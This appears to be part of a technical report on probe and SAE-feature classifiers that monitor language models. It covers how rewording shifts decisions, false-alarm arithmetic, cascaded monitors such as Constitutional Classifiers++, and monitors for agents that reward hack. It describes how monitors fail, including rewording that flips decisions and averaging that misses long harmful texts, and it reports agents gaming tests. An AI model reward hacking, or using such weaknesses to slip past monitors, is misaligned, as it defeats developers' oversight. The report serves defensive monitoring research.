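The classifier is an elastic-net probe, a logistic regression with L1 and L2 penalties. It has non-zero weights on 415 SAE features at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and on 862 at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. Mei and Ma chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless validation prompts, then froze the weights and threshold. The table gives the test results, with ranges covering six kinds of rewording.

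| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, original prompts | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate, original prompts | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| AUROC, original prompts | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| AUROC, reworded prompts | 0.926–0.938 | 0.906–0.923 |
| Decisions that changed after rewording | 4.2–8.0% | 5.5–9.5% |

The false positive rate was 7.3% (11 of 150 harmless prompts) even before any rewording, above the 5% target. This could be chance, because with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 13%. A developer who wants a reliable limit on false positives needs far more harmless validation examples.

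#### Why a stable AUROC can hide changed decisions

Rewording lowered AUROC by no more than 0.015 but changed up to 9.5% of decisions. This is possible because scores can cross the threshold without changing their order. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.7, two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. If rewording adds 0.15 to every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the classifier now flags the harmless prompt that rose from 0.5 to 0.65.

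Something similar may have happened with Gemma. Compared with small local edits, added text and changes of presentation produced higher scores for both harmful and harmless prompts, moving the harmless ones closer to the threshold or over it. A threshold set on the original wording would then produce more false alarms and fewer misses.

Mei and Ma do not report the frozen classifiers' recall or false positive rate after rewording, but the share of decisions that changed limits how much either could have worsened. On Llama, 9.5% of all decisions changed, which equals 19% of the decisions for one class when there are as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. The false positive rate would rise from 6% to 25% if every change were a new false alarm, and recall would fall from about 67% to 48% if every change were a newly missed harmful prompt. The true effect must be smaller unless all the changes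 were of one kind, and some may have corrected earlier mistakes.

Fomin found an even larger shift between datasets. With raw activations, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another. Across all held-out data, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. However, a developer would need labels from a new dataset to find its best threshold.

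#### Which features changed

In a separate experiment, Mei and Ma measured how rewording a prompt changed which features were active. They used 1,000 ordinary prompts, 27 SAEs and eight language models. For each rewording, they divided the number of features active on both versions of the prompt by the number active on at least one. This overlap was 0.69–0.78 for small edits, but only 0.36–0.39 when they added text or changed the presentation. After these larger changes, nearly half of the active features had been inactive on the original prompt.

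Many features can change with little effect on the classifier's output if they have small weights or their effects cancel out, which is probably why AUROC fell so little. But the amount of change in the features did not reliably predict the effect on decisions. One type of small edit lowered Llama's AUROC to 0.907, almost as low as the worst case with added text.

Mei and Ma also looked for features that changed substantially and in a consistent direction across several versions of the same prompt. About 20 such features accounted for much of the change in a prompt's score. Restoring them to their original values in the classifier's calculation removed 72% of the errors on reworded prompts. The features with the largest weights mattered less because many of them hardly changed. A developer who examines only the largest weights could therefore miss the features that make decisions unstable.

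This method can diagnose errors but not correct them during use, because it needs the original prompt and selects a different list of features for each prompt and type of rewording. Training on reworded prompts is more practical. When Mei and Ma added five reworded versions of each training prompt, the Gemma classifiers missed an average of 18–20% of harmful reworded prompts and the Llama classifiers missed about 24%. Before retraining, the Gemma classifiers had missed 23% of harmful prompts in their original wording, and the Llama classifiers 33%. Without false positive rates for the retrained classifiers, it is unclear how much of this gain came from flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

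Mei and Ma did not test a dense probe on the same prompts, so their results do not show whether SAE features are less stable than raw activations. The type of SAE may matter. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) describes a problem specific to the top-k rule. In its examples from ordinary news text, a feature ranked 128th by strength on one sentence but between 134th and 223rd on a paraphrase. If the SAE keeps only the 128 strongest features, even a slight drop in rank turns that feature off completely. Mei and Ma's two classifiers used JumpReLU SAEs, which avoid this particular problem.

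### Keeping related examples together

Near-copies can inflate results in any field where examples come in families. Yu and Olson (2026), in *VFUSE*, trained SAEs on the activations of AI models that design or predict protein structures, and used logistic regression to separate hazardous proteins from harmless ones. The study extends SAE features beyond text, but its labels describe known proteins that the researchers gave to the models, not newly invented ones.

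A random split can put a protein in the training set and a close relative, which resembles it, in the test set. Yu and Olson compared random splits with grouped splits, which keep related proteins in the same set. The table gives the AUROC at the block (layer) where SAE features did best.

| Input | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| SAE features | 0.877 | 0.817 |

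Replacing the random split with a grouped one lowered the score by 0.060 for SAE features and by 0.100 for raw activations. The features' advantage therefore grew from 0.014 to 0.054, which would be consistent with SAE features generalising better.

The evidence for this advantage is weak. The five parts of the data had only 275 test examples in total, and the SAE classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.982 across them. With grouped splits at the other two blocks of the same model, SAE features and raw activations were within 0.02 of each other. On a second model, SAE features did slightly worse than raw activations on these data, though they did up to 0.041 better on another dataset. The gain of 0.054 is also probably overstated, because it comes from the block with the largest gain.

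Yu and Olson also found a single feature with an AUROC of 0.819, about the same as the full classifier on grouped data. But they picked it from 12,288 features using the same examples they measured it on, so the comparison favours the single feature.

### Separating a new harm from a new source

A new dataset may contain familiar harms from an unfamiliar source, so a classifier can work on it without having learned to detect new harms. Fomin tested part of this problem by leaving whole categories of attack out of training. For plain harmful requests, the classifier on raw activations had a recall of 71.1% when one of the two datasets was left out, but 44.6% when both were, because this removed the closest training examples. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, leaving out the whole category reduced recall by only about one point.

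These categories describe how an attacker makes a request, not what harm would follow. Even when the training data lacked both sets of plain harmful requests, the remaining jailbreaks may have asked for the same kinds of content. Google DeepMind's out-of-distribution set likewise changed the sources and the jailbreaks together, so it cannot show how well a classifier detects an unfamiliar kind of harm.

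A test for new harms would have to vary the harm and the source separately. For example, a developer could remove every example of fraud from the training data and then test on:

- fraud from a source that supplied other training examples, to measure the effect of a new harm;
- familiar harms from a new source, to measure the effect of the source;
- fraud from a new source, to measure both together.

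Each test also needs harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in source, topic and phrasing. For fraud, these could include requests for advice on recognising a scam. David and Fomin instead ranked the malicious prompts from every held-out dataset against the same pool of harmless prompts. This makes scores comparable between datasets, but a classifier could still score higher if the malicious prompts have a style that the harmless pool lacks.

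The developer should fix every setting, including the threshold, before seeing the test labels. Recall and the false positive rate should then be reported separately for each test. Reworded copies of an example should stay on the same side of the split as the original, both when training the classifier and when choosing its settings.

The language experiments by Wang, Fomin, and Mei and Ma all classify prompts. Responses also carry traces of the model that wrote them, because models differ in typical length, layout and refusal style. If most harmful answers in a dataset come from one model and most refusals from another, a classifier can learn to tell the models apart instead of detecting harm. A test on harmful outputs should hold out entire models as well as prompts, and include both harmful and harmless answers from each model.

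## Alarm thresholds and false positives in deployed monitors

An operator who deploys a harm classifier has to choose a threshold and accept the false alarms it produces. Harmful sessions are usually rare, so even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Recent studies of monitors for real traffic therefore report how much harm a classifier catches at a low, fixed false positive rate. Most of these monitors are dense probes, but Rakuten's detector of personal data uses SAE features.

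### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the total weight. Suppose two classifiers have identical curves above 1%, but below it the first catches 95% of harmful texts and the second catches none. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, yet only the first is useful to an operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of 0.9%.

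The simplest remedy is to report recall at a fixed false positive rate, usually 1%. The researcher sets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless test texts score above it, then measures the share of harmful texts that do. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for dense probes that detect conversations about chemical and biological weapons, but notes that a single point on the ROC curve is sensitive to noise. With 500 harmless texts, for example, the five highest-scoring ones determine the threshold.

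Their preferred measure is log-space AUROC, which puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only the range from 0.1% to 10%. If $R(F)$ is the recall at false positive rate $F$, the measure is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\log} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} R(10^u)\,du$$

Logarithmic AUROC averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUROC, rates above 10% make up 90% of the range. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both measures, but random guessing scores about 0.02 on the logarithmic measure and 0.5 on the ordinary one. A logarithmic score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance, even though 0.6 would be a poor ordinary AUROC.

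The same improvement can look small in AUROC and large in recall at a low false positive rate. On tests about biological weapons with Llama 3.1 8B, a new training method raised AUROC from 97.40% to 98.21%. He et al. report that recall at a 1% false positive rate rose by 35.55% and log-space AUROC by 16.80%, but it is unclear whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If recall had started at 40%, for example, it would have reached about 54% with a relative increase or 76% with an increase in percentage points, and either change would matter a great deal to an operator.

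### False alarms among a million sessions

What a false positive rate means in practice depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Suppose an operator monitors a million sessions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 5.5% raises 930 true alarms and 0.055 × 999,000 = 54,945 false ones. Its precision is 930 out of 55,875, or 1.7%, so about 59 of every 60 alarms are false. In general, with base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

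$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The table gives the results for four thresholds or classifiers on the same traffic.

| Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8.7% | 940 | 86,913 | 1.1% |
| 93% | 5.5% | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 93% | 1% | 930 | 9,990 | 8.5% |
| 93% | 0.1% | 930 | 999 | 48% |

A small gain in recall can add many false alarms. If a lower threshold raised recall from 93% to 94% and the false positive rate from 5.5% to 8.7%, the operator would catch ten more harmful sessions and receive 31,968 more false alarms. Raising recall alone barely improves precision, since even perfect recall at a false positive rate of 5.5% would give a precision of only 1.8%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate of harmful sessions.

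A classifier with an F1 of 0.90 on a balanced test set could have a precision below 1% on traffic with 1,000 harmful outputs in every million. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, it would raise 900 true alarms and 99,900 false ones per million outputs. Small shifts in scores also matter, because each additional percentage point of false positives adds 9,990 false alarms. The changes that Mei and Ma observed after rewording prompts could therefore add many false alarms in deployment.

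Measuring such low rates takes many harmless examples. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless test texts, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 false alarms among the million sessions.

### Which harmless texts to count

The false positive rate also depends on the choice of harmless texts. In tests of one probe, He and colleagues paired the same harmful chemistry exchanges with seven sets of harmless texts. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

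| Harmless texts | Number of texts | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science exam questions | 626 | 99.9% |
| ChemPile, chemistry texts | 685 | 94.5% |
| WildChat, users' messages on other subjects | 974 | 87.6% |
| GPQA, very difficult science questions | 546 | 81.2% |
| Ether0, chemistry problems | 325 | 78.3% |
| WildChat, users' messages about chemistry | 895 | 68.0% |
| SmolInstruct, molecule design tasks | 50 | 62.3% |

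A developer who measured false alarms only on exam questions would expect almost none, but real users' chemistry questions were much harder to tell apart from harmful exchanges. The SmolInstruct score is unreliable because a sample of 50 texts cannot measure false positive rates between 0% and 2%, and about two-thirds of the logarithmic range lies below 2%.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, study cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble common, useful requests about defending computers. An SAE detector needs testing on both kinds of request, since a feature for computer vulnerabilities could fire on either.

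### Smoothing scores across tokens

Many false alarms come from isolated words. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a probe labeled a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. Detectors built on SAE features can make similar mistakes. NExT-Guard stops a response when the score at one token passes its threshold, and the Qwen Team's rule triggers when a single feature fires once.

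Anthropic's approach is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a dense probe on activations from all layers of the monitored model. The probe gives each token a score $z_t$, and training uses the average of the latest $M = 16$ scores:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 ordinary tokens score −2 each and one technical term scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which is below a threshold of 0. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1 and the monitor raises an alarm. The deployed system uses an exponential moving average, which combines the newest score with the previous average. This has a similar effect but stores only one number between tokens.

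Each label applies to a whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving a low score to the opening of a harmful exchange, even if that opening is harmless. Averaging does not solve this problem. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the training error at each position in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t}$. Positions with low scores then have little effect on training, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange carries a large penalty. Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

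He and colleagues argue that this weighting still lets a few words dominate the result. Their method averages the eight highest-scoring windows, so one suspicious passage has less influence. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. In the chemistry tests, the method raised log-space AUROC from 73.5% to 76.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 76.4% to 78.1% on Gemma 2 9B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, but the higher score had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so that gain is less certain.

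Averaging over too much text creates the opposite problem of false negatives, harmful texts that the classifier misses. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that Google DeepMind measured a false negative rate of 99% on long harmful texts, using linear probes that were trained on short texts and average over the whole input. The team's improved probes use a maximum in place of the weighted average. Averaging over a short window is a compromise that smooths out single words without diluting a harmful passage across thousands of tokens.

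A developer could smooth an SAE detector's score in the same way without retraining the SAE. For example, averaging NExT-Guard's weighted sum over 16 tokens would reduce false alarms from features that fire on one stray word. Averaging could also delay alarms or make the detector miss harm that appears in only a word or two, so the developer would need to test the smoothed detector separately.

### Using a second classifier

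An operator can send the sessions a probe flags to a more accurate classifier, usually a language model, instead of refusing them all. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes need about a millionth of the computation that language-model monitors do, and that using the two in sequence worked better than using either alone.

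The second classifier changes the false positive rate the operator can accept from the probe. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The table shows two thresholds for the probe, again with 1,000 harmful sessions in a million.

| Probe's threshold | Sessions sent on | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Final precision |
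|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: recall 70%, false positive rate 1% | 10,690 | 665 | 100 | 87% |
| Loose: recall 93%, false positive rate 5.5% | 55,875 | 884 | 549 | 62% |

The loose threshold catches 219 more harmful sessions and adds 449 final false alarms, compared with 44,955 without the second classifier. Most of the probe's false alarms use some computation but do not lead to a refusal, so a false positive rate of 5.5% can be reasonable for a probe that only passes sessions to a second classifier. Recall matters more at this stage because the second classifier never receives the harmful sessions that the probe misses.

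The example assumes that the second classifier does equally well at both thresholds. In practice, it receives only the harmless sessions that the probe flagged, so it may flag a larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. This is less of a problem when the two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with those of a fine-tuned language model than the scores of two fine-tuned language models did with each other.

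The probe's score does not have to be an accurate probability. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes consistently underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. An operator can correct for this by choosing the threshold on representative harmless traffic instead of defaulting to 0.5.

### Anthropic's production-grade system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies this design to conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It classifies both the user's prompt and the response while the model is writing. The dense probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that writes the response. If its score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 classifies the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

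$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −6, the final score is −1.6. With a cutoff of 0, the system would let the response continue even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

Anthropic ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the existing service. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second classifier, and the system's final refusal rate was 0.05%. The 5.5% includes any harmful traffic the probe flagged, but if no more than 0.1% of all traffic was harmful, the probe's false positive rate was at least 5.4%.

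The final false positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%, even if every refusal was a mistake. Calculating precision would require labels for the refused queries, and recall would require knowing how many harmful queries the system let through. Cunningham and colleagues instead measured robustness by asking testers to find serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

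| System | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One language model for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Dense probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it needs less computation. The new system used about an eighth as much as the one with two language models, although it refused slightly more queries. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers in 2025, but their own version of that design refused only 0.073% of queries.

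The difference in vulnerabilities is less certain. Testers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system. They would have found 1.7 on average at the rate for two language models in sequence, so chance could easily explain the difference.

The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned language models did at the same refusal rate on ordinary chat. This fits the chemistry results of He and colleagues, so researchers and students may face a higher false positive rate than the average user.

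#### What a feature-based first stage would have to match

An SAE could supply the inputs for the first stage, but the study compares only dense probes and language models. The amount of computation alone would not rule out SAE features. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a probe on 46 layers that takes about 188,000 multiplications per token. A detector with 32 SAE features on Qwen3-8B takes about 131,000 if it can skip the rest of the encoder.

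A dense probe's accuracy may be harder for an SAE-based classifier to match. He and colleagues found that their dense probe worked best with activations from every layer, and that using fewer layers consistently made it worse. In their chemistry tests, the outputs of feed-forward modules also worked better than the residual stream, raising log-space AUROC by 6.6 to 12 points. Many studies of SAE features take both the features and the dense probe's inputs from the residual stream at one layer, so they may underestimate how well the dense probes that a developer would deploy perform. A developer could train SAEs for more layers and components, but selecting features from all of them would make the list longer and harder to inspect.

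### Rakuten's detector for personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that Rakuten put into service to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages to its AI agents, so that they could be removed before further processing. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, calls it the first known business use of SAEs in a safeguard for language models. The detector looks for personal data in users' messages, whereas this report concerns harmful text in model outputs.

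The activations come from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 12, using English and Japanese text. A random forest then uses the feature values at each token to classify it as one of the four types of personal data or as none. The deployed detector can use all the features, not just a short list chosen by a person.

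To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained the classifiers entirely on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones. The classifier with SAE features had higher recall on real messages than classifiers with raw activations, and its performance fell less between synthetic and real data. This is the opposite of Google DeepMind's result on harmful prompts. Goodfire was surprised by it and suggests several possible reasons:

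- The change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies.
- The SAE has only eight times as many features as the activation has entries, while many earlier SAEs had 32 times as many.
- The detector classifies individual tokens, not whole prompts.
- Many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

Language may be especially important. On synthetic data, SAE features did better than raw activations in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. Goodfire used different SAEs for these comparisons, so language is not the only difference, but an English harm detector may not get the same advantage.

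The choice of classifier may also have contributed to the worse results on raw activations. Goodfire's main classifier on raw activations used boosted decision trees, the best of the types Goodfire tried, but Anthropic had found that decision trees work better on features than on raw activations. Attention-based probes on raw activations, which don't use decision trees, came closer to the SAE classifier on real messages but still did worse.

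A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, was a stronger competitor. It matched the SAE classifier when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and did better when covering at least half of them was enough. Goodfire argues that SAE features are still useful because a developer can add new detectors to the same small model with little extra computation, an advantage that dense probes share.

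The SAE classifier had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. An F1 of 96% means that precision and recall were both at least about 92% on the test data. The false positive rate can't be calculated from F1 alone, because F1 doesn't count the harmless text that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. Prompted language models with comparable performance cost 10 to 500 times as much, but Goodfire notes that the saving would be the same with raw activations.

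Rakuten could also accept more false alarms than a developer who refuses flagged requests. A missed address exposes a user's private information, while a false alarm may only remove a harmless phrase from a message. Goodfire therefore prioritized recall, and a threshold that works well for Rakuten could be much too low for a harm classifier.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

In September 2026, Goodfire described monitors for reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's test without doing what its developer wanted, for example by copying a memorised solution instead of solving the problem itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50–96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks. The monitors use the activations of the model doing the task, so they are closer to judging a model's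 own output than most of the prompt classifiers are.

The signal is a direction in the space of activations. Goodfire found it with simple synthetic code examples, using a difference in means:

$$d = \text{mean}_{\text{hacking}}(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{honest}}(x)$$

Multiplying an activation by $d$ and applying a threshold to the resulting score gives a linear classifier on raw activations. Goodfire calls its monitors activation probes, the same term it used in the Rakuten study for classifiers without an SAE. These monitors therefore appear to be dense probes, and their results are not evidence for SAE features.

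Goodfire interpreted the direction much as researchers interpret an SAE feature, by finding the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One text was about computers designed to do well on a speed test without being fast in normal use, and another was about a program that hid information to cheat. This check does not require an SAE, as Kantamneni and colleagues had found with their punctuation cue.

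Goodfire reports that the probes also catch cases that language models miss when monitoring the agent's written reasoning. This suggests that the two methods make partly different mistakes.

Precision is much higher here than in the example with a million sessions because reward hacking is so common in these runs. A monitor with a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 5.5% has a precision of 1.7% when one session in 1,000 is harmful, but about 94% when half of the runs involve reward hacking. If 96% of runs do, even a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 96%. To find out how often a monitor would interrupt honest work, a developer has to measure its false positive rate on honest runs. At a base rate of 96%, collecting 1,000 honest runs would take about 25,000 runs in total.
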